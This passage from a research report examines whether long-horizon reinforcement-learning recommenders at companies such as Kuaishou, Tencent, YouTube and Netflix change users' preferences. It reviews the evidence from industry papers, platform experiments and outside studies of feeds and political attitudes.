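*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes Tencent's version, which runs on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users. It sets 12 weights based on a user's profile and reactions to the last 500 videos. The reward combines viewing time, the share of each video played, and actions such as likes and comments. The researchers set the importance of each by analysing how it relates to the time users later spend in the app. One reason they give for looking past the immediate response is that a recommendation "may affect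 user preference later".

Tencent's system plans only to the end of a session, with a discount factor of 0.95. The dataset contains about 11.2 million interactions in 3.1 million sessions, roughly 3.6 per session, so the system usually plans over only a few steps. Tencent retrains the system every day on the past three days of data.

Kuaishou's system looks past the session. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, train it to bring users back sooner, by minimizing

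T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the time between one visit and the next, and γ is 0.95. Rewards within a visit are not discounted. The fourteenth gap counts about half as much as the first, which is a week ahead for someone who opens the app twice a day and four weeks ahead for someone who opens it every other day. Because return times are noisy and arrive late, training also rewards watch time and interactions.

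At each request, the system sets eight weights on predictions such as viewing time, likes, follows and comments, and the ranker uses them to pick six videos. The system's inputs include the user's age, gender, location and overall statistics, and what happened in the last three requests. It can therefore do for each kind of user what the analyst in the parking example did for everyone. If commenting brings some people back sooner, the system can raise the weight on comments for them, whether or not commenting has changed their tastes.

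Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 in a basic version of the system cut the average return time from 2.001 to 1.961 days, or about 2%. Other training techniques cut it further, to 1.892 days. They report that 0.95 worked better than other values in the live system, but give no figures. Counting later visits therefore seems to help, but it could do so by identifying which weights satisfy people's existing preferences.

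### Rewarding attachment to a creator

Kuaishou has since built a system whose reward is based on the relationship between one user and one creator. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) train it on clicks, substantial views, follows and paid gifts over all the user's encounters with that creator. They expect users to progress from clicking to following to sending gifts, and say they aim to strengthen "mutual stickiness".

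The system scales each candidate's existing ranking score up or down, usually for fewer than 300 candidates. Its record of each user-candidate pair includes the total watch time, the number of gifts, and the number of requests since their last encounter. These are the inputs a learning algorithm needs to detect that repeated exposure to something makes a person respond to it more.

The horizon can be very long because it is measured in encounters, not requests or days. In offline tests, a discount factor of 0.9 worked best. At that value, the tenth encounter after the current one still counts for 35% of its full value, and if the pair meets once a week, that encounter is more than two months away. However, the engineers could link an encounter to the previous one in only 47% of cases. They therefore trained another model to predict the pair's record at the next encounter, so the learner's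 estimates of future value depend partly on predictions.

Kuaishou gave the system to more than 20 million users of the live-streaming feed on Kwai, another of its apps, between July and October 2024. Revenue rose by 38.64%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. The number of people who sent gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If the revenue comes from gifts, the average giver spent about 32% more.

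Of the published systems, this one comes closest to Russell's description because it rewards later behaviour, records exposure and can act on each creator separately. But someone who discovers a singer and starts sending gifts may have liked that kind of music all along, so revenue doesn't show whether their taste changed.

The *Survey* describes a long-horizon system at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that rewards a new product's later sales. It records the history of the product instead of the user, steps forward one day at a time and uses a discount factor of 0.5. In a one-week test in 2021, the value of new products sold rose by 18%. The system's reward could increase if shoppers in general came to like a product, but it has no record of individual shoppers that it could use to cultivate their tastes.

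### Newer deployments and the fate of older ones

Companies have continued to publish papers on such systems. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, comparing a policy that maximizes reward over a whole session with one that maximizes it one step at a time. The session-level policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, which are large effects for a mature platform.

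In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest trains a model on later behaviour by labelling whether people return to an item they saved, either the same day or within a week. Engineers can train any supervised model on behaviour a week after a recommendation if they wait a week before labelling the data. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the model increased clicks on revisited items by 0.95% to 1.42%, with a larger effect for the seven-day measure. Returning to a saved recipe is a fairly good sign that the recommendation was useful, and it doesn't require any change in taste.

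*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026) reported tests on Pinterest's main feed in which training on rewards that come after a user's immediate response produced statistically significant gains. The tests ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. Pinterest's main measure, "successful sessions," correlates with how many days people were active over two weeks.

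Companies announce launches more readily than retirements, so it is harder to establish which of the older systems still run. Ie and colleagues reported testing SlateQ but did not report launching it. By 2024, the learned formula was competing with one tuned by Bayesian optimization, so YouTube had not yet switched its final ranking to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Kuaishou had fully launched their system. But that system sets weights for a chain of separate models, and Kuaishou built its newer OneRec to replace such a chain, so the older system may no longer run.

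That replacement may have shortened the horizon. Matveev and colleagues write that neither OneRec nor a similar system called OxygenREC optimizes long-term reward. A company can therefore adopt newer methods and use more reinforcement learning while its recommender optimizes over a shorter horizon.

### Whether tastes move within the horizon

A system has an incentive to shift preferences only if the later gains in reward outweigh the initial loss within the horizon. Suppose a recommendation lowers reward now and permanently raises it at each later step. In a four-step Tencent session, this is worthwhile only if each later step gains more than 37% of what the first step lost. With Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 per visit, a gain of just over 5% of that loss per visit is enough.

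Preference changes that increase reward within a single session are probably mostly short-lived. Three videos about volcanoes may make someone want a fourth, and a system with a horizon of 4 to 10 hours can exploit that, but the appetite may be gone the next day. Political views and musical tastes probably take longer to form. A short horizon weakens the incentive to shift them but doesn't always remove it, because the system would still earn a little reward along the way if each step towards the shift made the user respond slightly more.

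SlateQ and both of the Kuaishou systems can estimate a long process from short logs. They add the current reward to the model's own estimate of what the next visit or encounter is worth, which lets them combine short stretches of many people's histories without following anyone from start to finish. YouTube's learned formula can't do this, because it counts only the rewards already in its logs.

To combine the stretches correctly, the system must be able to detect how far a user has already changed. For most topics, Tencent's record of 500 videos would reveal a growing interest. Cai and colleagues' system receives individual reactions to only about 18 recent videos, plus overall statistics, so it would miss many changes in taste. It also controls only eight weights, so it can favour videos that people comment on, but it can't selectively promote chess videos to make someone a chess player.

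### What the live gains measure

The live tests had different baselines, and most changed more than the horizon.

| System | Baseline | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, nominating videos | The same learner without the factor for multiple videos | Watch time +0.85% |
| YouTube, SlateQ | Myopic ranker with the same inputs | More engagement time |
| YouTube, learned formula | Formula tuned by Bayesian optimization | Satisfaction +0.21%, then +0.66% from a better model of how people read a list |
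| Facebook, push notifications | Supervised predictions | More activity and meaningful interactions |
| Tencent, 12 weights | Bayesian optimization | Time in app +2.55% |
| Kuaishou, return time | Automatic search for weights | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
| Kuaishou, creators (short video) | Existing ranking | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| RecoMind | Greedy one-step policy | Videos watched +8.85% |

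These figures show that the new recommender performed better, which could be because it served existing tastes better, kept satisfied people from leaving, or changed what people liked. None of them measures what a person would choose from a fixed set of items before and after using the system.

Much of Tencent's gain came from something other than planning. The standard version of its reinforcement learner raised time in the app by 2.216%, compared with 0.376% for personalized weights that aimed only at immediate satisfaction. That suggests planning helped, although the two methods also used different networks and training. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the same learner, with the same horizon, only on data from purely random exploration, its gain fell to 0.862%. Better training data therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement.

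Kuaishou's results built up over time, so they could more easily reflect a change in users. In the test of return times, the advantage in app opens grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until about day 100 and then levelled off. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training. People could also have been forming a habit, and because the recommender and its users were changing together, the curve is consistent with either explanation. Even if users did form a habit of opening Kuaishou, their preferences among videos may not have changed.

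SlateQ and RecoMind provide the best evidence that planning itself improves results, because both tested planners against recommenders that looked only one step ahead. But a planner can gain a lot without changing users' preferences. It can pass over a misleading video that would get a click and end the session, or try an unfamiliar topic to find out whether the user likes it. Both are easier than cultivating a new taste, because they rely on preferences users already have. This is Freitas-Groff's argument applied to systems that do plan. Outside RecoMind and live streaming, the published gains are small enough that better matching could plausibly account for them.

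The argument is weakest for Kuaishou's creator system, which is rewarded when a follower becomes a paying fan. The system gets the same reward whether it finds a creator the user would have paid anyway or shows her one until she wants to pay, so serving her existing tastes and deepening her attachment are not clearly separate strategies.

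## Experiments run inside platforms

The live tests in company papers mostly measure how much people use a new recommender while it is running. A few experiments inside platforms come closer to measuring lasting changes in users, because the researchers kept following people after the experimental treatment ended or used a design that distinguishes changes in users from changes in their feeds. The companies ran these experiments for other reasons, such as promoting sleep or deciding how many ads to show.

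### A sleep campaign that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the campaign increased late-night use.

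The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. It added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of every reminder clip for those users between 1 and 5 a.m. from April 29 to May 6. The bonus made a clip more likely, but not certain, to reach their feeds, and it switched off once a user had received one reminder. Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half from the treatment group and half from the control group.

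In the treatment group, 18.48% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.26% in the control group, where ordinary ranking could still show the clips. The two groups had used the app about equally the week before. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group and total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same. Total use also stayed the same among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week.

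Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the boost ended and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use was a little under 1% higher for six weeks, though each weekly estimate is only borderline significant. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

These averages cover the whole treatment group, but the boost gave a reminder to only about 16 more people in every hundred. If those people account for the entire difference, their late-night use rose by about 91% (14.75 divided by 0.162). The paper's estimate for people who saw a reminder because of the boost is 92.85%, along with a 13.51% rise in total use. For someone who spends the platform's typical 1.8 hours a day on the app, that rise in total use is almost 15 extra minutes a day. The cause would be one short clip among the roughly 3,200 videos the feed offers a typical user over eight days.

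The 92.85% overstates the change in these people's habits, because it is relative to the average late-night use of all users, including the third who never opened the app at those hours. Relative to the average for the other two-thirds, the rise is about 60%. It would be smaller if the people who received reminders were up at night more than most, as seems likely. The estimate also assumes that the campaign affected only people who saw a reminder. Even a 60% rise is more than a single clip would plausibly cause on its own, and Luo, Yao and Zhang think the feed caused most of it.

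In their account, people's responses to the clips retrained the recommender. A feed that rarely shows celebrity content collects little data on who would enjoy it, so the system can go on underestimating someone's interest. Their model also assumes that the platform ignores small revisions to its estimate. The revised estimate is

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true taste

where w is the weight that the system gives to the new data. Suppose a user's true taste for celebrity content is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system's estimate is 0.5, and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. If ordinary browsing produces so little data that w is 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.52 and the feed stays as it was. If her response to a boosted clip raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.7 and the feed changes. The boost then ends, but the system keeps its new estimate.

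### A discovered taste or a changed one

Luo, Yao and Zhang interpret the result as the discovery of a taste people already had. Their model assumes that true taste is fixed, so it can't support that interpretation by itself.

The campaign may instead have changed what people liked. A friendly video from a favourite actor at 2 a.m. could give someone a taste for celebrity videos, or for using the app at that hour. Or a viewer may have watched one clip out of curiosity, which changed the feed, and weeks of new material may then have created the taste. In every case, a recommender that learns from behaviour would serve more of the same.

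The researchers consider one version of this alternative, in which the clips acted as advertisements for celebrity content, and three of their tests are relevant to it. The first two use the mix of videos in people's feeds and the watch rate, which is the fraction of recommended videos that people watched. The table gives the treatment group's figures relative to the control group's for five of the 38 categories.

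| Category | Share of recommendations, campaign week | Share of recommendations, next eight weeks | Watch rate, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.85% | +3.89% | +1.35% |
| Anime | +2.19% | +2.45% | +0.94% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.46% | +0.58% | +0.84% |
| Current affairs | −1.83% | −1.29% | +0.11% (not significant) |
| Books | −2.42% | −2.41% | +0.57% |

A category's share tended to grow more if, before the campaign, it had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. This is good evidence of a lasting change in the feed, but it doesn't show why the feed changed. Celebrity videos gained less than games and then lost more than half of their gain, which is hard to reconcile with the discovery account. Time of day may explain part of the pattern. The ranker takes it into account, so people who stay up later may get a different mix simply because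 they are watching at a different hour.

Watch rates rose in almost every category, and the size of the rise was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the biggest increases should have been in celebrity videos and similar categories. Luo, Yao and Zhang infer that the recommender became better at choosing videos within each category. The result is evidence against a new taste for celebrities in particular, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't exclude a broader change, such as a stronger liking for the app. They point out that live-stream viewing didn't rise, but someone could become fonder of the short-video feed alone. The watch rate also can't show whether viewers became keener or the videos were better chosen, because the two groups were offered different videos.

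For the third test, the researchers divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content their feeds had contained before the campaign. They expected the largest changes in the middle, where the system had some evidence of interest but was still unsure. The celebrity share of recommendations barely changed in the group with the most earlier exposure. It rose by 1.13% in the next group, 1.71% in the middle group, and 0.62% in each of the two groups with the least exposure. But the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The researchers also concede that advertising could produce the same pattern, because it may work less well on people who already love or dislike something.

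If the system had found a lasting taste, the gain should have persisted, but the late-night effect halved within a week and roughly halved again by the eighth week. People may have had only a temporary interest, or the control group may have caught up through shared training data, a problem with A/B tests described earlier.

Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, a difference of borderline significance. This small difference counts against the idea that the clips created new late-night habits, and the reminders may have worked as intended for a few people.

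Users seem somewhat more likely to have discovered existing tastes than to have developed a new taste for celebrities, but the experiment can't separate either from a more general change in users. Even if preferences did shift, there is no sign that training rewarded the recommender for shifting them. The platform chose the clips and the boost in order to reduce use, so any shift was a by-product. That could change if companies used such campaigns to probe hidden tastes, as the paper suggests, and kept the ones that increased use.

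### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

Google had to solve a similar problem when it studied search ads. Suppose a new version of the results page shows more ads, and people click on 4% of them instead of 5%. The extra ads may be worse, or people may have become less willing to click on ads in general.

Hohnhold and colleagues separated these explanations by showing both groups the same version after the test. Suppose the group that had seen more ads now clicks on 4.7% of ads, and the other group still clicks on 5%. Both groups now see the same kind of page, so the remaining difference of 0.3 percentage points must come from what they saw earlier. The other 0.7 points came from the ads on the page during the test. Google also treated both groups identically before the test to check that they behaved alike.

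The researchers had found it practically impossible to get the same answer from statistical adjustments, because the lasting effects were small and seasonal changes or updates elsewhere in the system could easily hide them. Giving all groups the same treatment afterward produces no result until the test is over, often after months. Google therefore added the comparison with daily redrawn groups described earlier, which shows the change in users as it happens.

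The researchers used that comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper on this work, attributed these shifts to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google based its cut in mobile search ads, described earlier, on this evidence.

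This method works if the same version of a system shows both groups the same things. That is roughly true of search ads, which depend heavily on what someone has just typed, but not of a personalized feed. In the eight weeks after the sleep campaign, the boost had ended and the same ranking rules applied to everyone, but the two groups' feeds still differed because the recommender had learned different things about them. The remaining gap in late-night use could therefore have come from changes in the users, their feeds or both.

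Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that Google's comparison with daily groups is biased for the same reason when a system personalizes what it shows. They derive designs that also intervene in the personalization. For example, the Chinese platform could have ranked both groups' videos for a day using only data from before the campaign. Any gap in behaviour that day would have been much better evidence that the users themselves had changed.

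### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

In 2019 Spotify tested whether personalized recommendations would get more people to listen to podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, everyone in the test had a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic data. Each person in the control group got the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

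Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, from about 0.077 to 0.099. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, since those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Among people who listened to at least one podcast, the variety of categories they listened to was 11.51% lower in the treatment group. Variety here is measured by entropy, which is zero if all of someone's listening is in one category and rises as it spreads evenly over more. This comparison isn't strictly causal, because personalization also changed who became a listener, but variety was also lower in a further analysis of people who would have listened under either version. Listeners in the treatment group also differed more from one another in which categories they listened to.

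Podcast streams that began outside the home screen, such as in search or the user's library, also rose by 10.47%, and their variety fell by 3.31%. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations could affect users' preferences. A simpler explanation is that users who discovered a podcast on the home screen later searched for the next episode, which requires no change in taste. The design made this likely, because the row of suggestions disappeared as soon as a user had streamed or followed any podcast.

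Holtz and colleagues tracked the same people for another two and a half months. The effects on the amount and variety of listening shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, on the home screen and elsewhere. They conclude that two weeks of personalized suggestions did not change long-term listening.

Spotify's later changes make this harder to interpret. The company briefly removed the row of suggestions, then relaunched the personalized version for everyone in late May, in a less prominent position. Podcasts became harder to find, but equally so for both groups, so the two groups were treated roughly alike during this period. A lasting difference in tastes could have gone undetected because podcasts were harder to find, or because the control group caught up once it also began to receive personalized suggestions.

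The effect of two weeks of podcast suggestions at Spotify faded quickly, while the effect of at most one boosted clip on the Chinese platform lasted for weeks. Spotify had fixed its suggestions in advance, so they did not adapt to what people played, whereas the Chinese feed kept adapting to people's responses. This fits Luo, Yao and Zhang's view that the lasting part of the effect came largely from the recommender. The two tests differ in many other ways, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

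### Long-running holdouts

Companies also measure slow effects by withholding changes from a small group of users for a long time. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook exclude a holdout group from all their tests to measure their combined effect. Facebook's holdout group made possible a nine-year experiment on what ads are worth to users. Spotify also had such a group in 2019 and left it out of the podcast test.

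Netflix published *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a holdout study of its recommender with 8.56 million subscribers. For 60 days, from February to April 2025, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it.

| Outcome | Updated recommender compared with frozen one |
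|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Titles and episodes played | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| First plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Recommendations and viewing both moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. An index of viewing concentration, which is high when a few titles dominate, fell by 1.2%. This is evidence against the idea that better recommenders always push audiences towards the same hits. But the index measures the whole audience's viewing, not each person's, and the Spotify experiment found that individuals' listening can narrow while listeners become less alike.

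The study also measures the combined effect of an outer loop's changes over two months. Each change had already passed its own test, and together they increased viewing. Some changed the training objective, for example by giving different weights to plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. Netflix released these alongside changes to the model's design and inputs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of changing the objective.

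The experiment also can't show whether anyone's preferences shifted. Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people have fixed tastes and a better recommender finds more of what suits them. They assume that people's responsiveness to a recommendation stayed the same throughout the 60 days. That may well be right, but they didn't test it by giving both groups the same recommendations afterwards. The gains held steady or grew during the test, which could be because users were changing or because the updated recommender kept receiving improvements.

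Longer tests can reveal slower effects, but they also create new errors. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists several, including survivorship bias, described earlier, in which less interested users leave and the average rises. Another error arises because many tests identify people by cookies, small files that browsers store. When someone deletes a cookie, the test may count her as a new user and assign her to the other group.

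Companies have also tested recommenders with different goals. YouTube's test of SlateQ, described in the previous section, compared a myopic ranker with a long-horizon one but measured engagement. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test of recommendations designed to keep users from leaving the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit. The test ran in late 2025, and its main outcome was whether users left. To make the comparison more precise, the researchers used data from before the test on some of what users wanted, such as whether they were willing to change careers. No platform appears to have published an experiment that gives users recommenders with different training objectives and then measures how much each one shifts their preferences.

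## Studies of users and feeds by outside researchers

Researchers outside the platforms can build an imitation of a platform, send automated accounts through the real one, analyse public records, or pay users to let software rearrange their feeds. They can't retrain YouTube's recommender or change what it is rewarded for. Some studies measure exposure, meaning what a recommender shows people. Others measure behaviour, such as clicks and likes, or attitudes, such as how warmly people feel towards a political party. Very few test for a preference shift by comparing what people would choose from the same items.

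### A displayed rating changes the viewer's own

Some recommenders display a predicted rating next to an item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether this number affects how much people say they like what they watch. In the first two, participants rated television programmes immediately after viewing them. Their ratings moved towards the displayed rating, and moved further when the researchers shifted the displayed rating further. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so having a number in mind does not fully explain it.

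This is good evidence that a recommender can influence how people judge something they have just seen. It is weaker evidence about preferences. The participants may have enjoyed the programme more, or they may only have adjusted their score towards a number they trusted, and neither would necessarily change what they chose later.

Anchoring of this kind also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system displays 4 and her rating moves 30% of the way towards it. She gives 3.3, so the system seems to be wrong by 0.7 stars instead of 1. If the company retrains on such ratings, the system predicts 3.3 for the next similar viewer, who gives about 3.1, and further retraining soon removes the error by bringing the prediction back to 3. Retraining does not do this in Hardt's watch-time example, where prominence permanently inflated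 the result.

### Bots that separate the recommender from the user

Someone who watches many far-right videos on YouTube will also get many far-right recommendations, but that doesn't show which caused the other. Earlier studies disagreed about the cause. Audits in which bots or paid volunteers followed recommendations by a fixed rule found ideological bias in the recommendations. Studies that tracked real users for months found that viewing of radical content did not rise over time on average, and that it matched what the same people looked at elsewhere on the web. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that studies should compare what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by following the recommender, and that neither kind of study did this.

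To make that comparison, they took 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of American desktop users. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right content, who are rare in the population. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos, so that the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the 60 videos the real person watched next. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

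The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's viewing history. It did not change as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign that recommendations led to ever more extreme content. An additional experiment with viewers of far-left content gave similar results. Some people had watched several far-right videos in a row just before the bots split up. These people later watched more partisan content than the bots that followed recommendations, which suggests that their own interests had changed.

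Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's viewing changes. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos following the switch, whether the far-right history was 30 or 120 videos long. They took longer to disappear from the homepage, especially after the 120-video history.

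The researchers list several limits. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, so the results don't apply to earlier versions. The data exclude viewing on phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The most important limit for this report is that bots have no preferences to change. The study counts whatever a real person watched as that person's preference, even if years of recommendations helped to form it. It measures exposure over 60 videos and finds that YouTube was not pulling people away from their existing habits towards the extremes, but it can't establish where those habits came from.

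The results are evidence against Russell's suggestion that recommenders move people towards extreme politics, at least on YouTube in 2023. They are weaker evidence against the general claim that recommenders change people because they are rewarded for it, since moving people towards popular, mainstream videos might be rewarded just as much.

### Twenty years of book ratings

Public records cover much longer periods than experiments do. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test a theory close to Russell's, that companies make customers more predictable by making their preferences harder to change. The study relies on a measure called barrier to exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed in 2019 for a film recommender. It starts with how strongly a user's ratings favour a category in a given period:

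c = sum over the books rated of (relevance to the category × stars)

A band extends two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average of c. A user counts as having changed preferences when c goes from above the band to below it, and the barrier is the sum of the values of c in between. Suppose a thriller reader scores above her band, then 12, 9 and 6 inside it, and then drops below. Her barrier is 27. If she had passed through the band with a single score of 9, her barrier would have been 9. A higher barrier is meant to show that she had to do more before the system could detect that she had lost interest.

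Barriers rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades, after adjusting for how many ratings each user made during the change. The analysis covers 84,806 changes by more than 50,000 users.

Those users are less than 1% of the roughly 15 million people in the dataset. Each had to have rated more than 20 books and crossed the band from top to bottom. Rystrøm concedes that the result therefore can't be extended to Amazon's customers in general. Rystrøm also acknowledges that there are few observations from the early years, and that public ratings are a poor substitute for the browsing and buying on which Amazon's recommender mostly relies, and concludes that the study fails to provide a "smoking gun".

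The selection also excludes the people who matter most to the theory. If Amazon had kept someone reading thrillers forever, that person would never drop below the band and so would have no barrier. If such people became more common, the study would not detect the increase.

The study measures a long-term change in rating behaviour, but its dataset contains no recommendations and no comparison group, so the rise could have causes other than a recommender that resists changes of taste. Because the formula adds up stars, the barrier would rise by 10% if customers rated every book 10% more generously. That couldn't explain the 43% increase on its own, since ratings stop at five stars. But readers might also lose interest in a genre more gradually when it offers more books or longer series.

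### People who train their own feeds

Ratings and clicks are also uncertain evidence because many people know that recommenders learn from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to get better recommendations later. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player always chose songs at random, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

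Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long people listened, and gave the rest no information. Participants in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second, although the player worked the same way for both.

The researchers also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Those expecting recommendations rated 3.6 more songs with a like or dislike, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm what they liked, which suggests that users may plan ahead even when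 the recommender does not.

Participants may only have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people expecting recommendations also made more use of controls the instructions never mentioned, such as pause and rewind. Still, the test was short and used an unfamiliar player, and its instructions drew attention to the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, though, nearly half the participants said they do similar things on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like because they fear getting too much of it, while others keep several accounts for different moods or browse in private mode.

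Suppose a man loves ballads but skips them because he doesn't want a feed full of them. He then reads that the app ignores skips and starts listening to ballads to the end. A researcher looking at the log might conclude that his taste for ballads had grown, when only his belief about the algorithm had changed. Conversely, if he came to love ballads but kept skipping them, the change in his preferences would not appear in the log.

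Users can also act together to influence what a platform recommends. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) cites large grassroots movements on social media that encourage people to interact with content for this purpose. A surge of likes during such a campaign is weak evidence of how many people have acquired a taste for the content.

### Switching an algorithm off, and on

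Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare similar people who have had different feeds and ask them directly about their attitudes. The best-known took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, they gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest with the usual ranking.

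Guess and colleagues report that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

The main criticism is that the experiment took an algorithm away from people who had been using it. If the algorithm had changed their views or the accounts they followed, those changes could have remained after it was removed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this by also switching the algorithm on. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

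| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who kept their original type of feed. All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change affected which party people identified with or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

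The algorithmic feed contained somewhat more conservative content than the chronological feed, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Anyone who then turned the algorithm off would have kept seeing those accounts. This is a plausible reason for Meta's null result, though the Meta experiment didn't test it.

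Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the asymmetry. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users, for example in how much control they want, and may respond differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. They also had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and they might differ on another platform or under another owner.

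It's also unclear how much of the effect was a change in preferences. People may only have discovered activists they would have liked anyway, or learned different things about Ukraine, and the experiment didn't check this by offering both groups the same posts and comparing their choices. The experiment is still good evidence that a working recommender can change political opinions, including beliefs.

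### Re-ranking posts in the browser

Other researchers have reordered posts themselves instead of choosing between a platform's own settings. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their software used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down as each person used the site. Over ten days, this changed affective polarization by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment was too short to establish whether the change lasts.

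*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, which covered Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable, and the fifth added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

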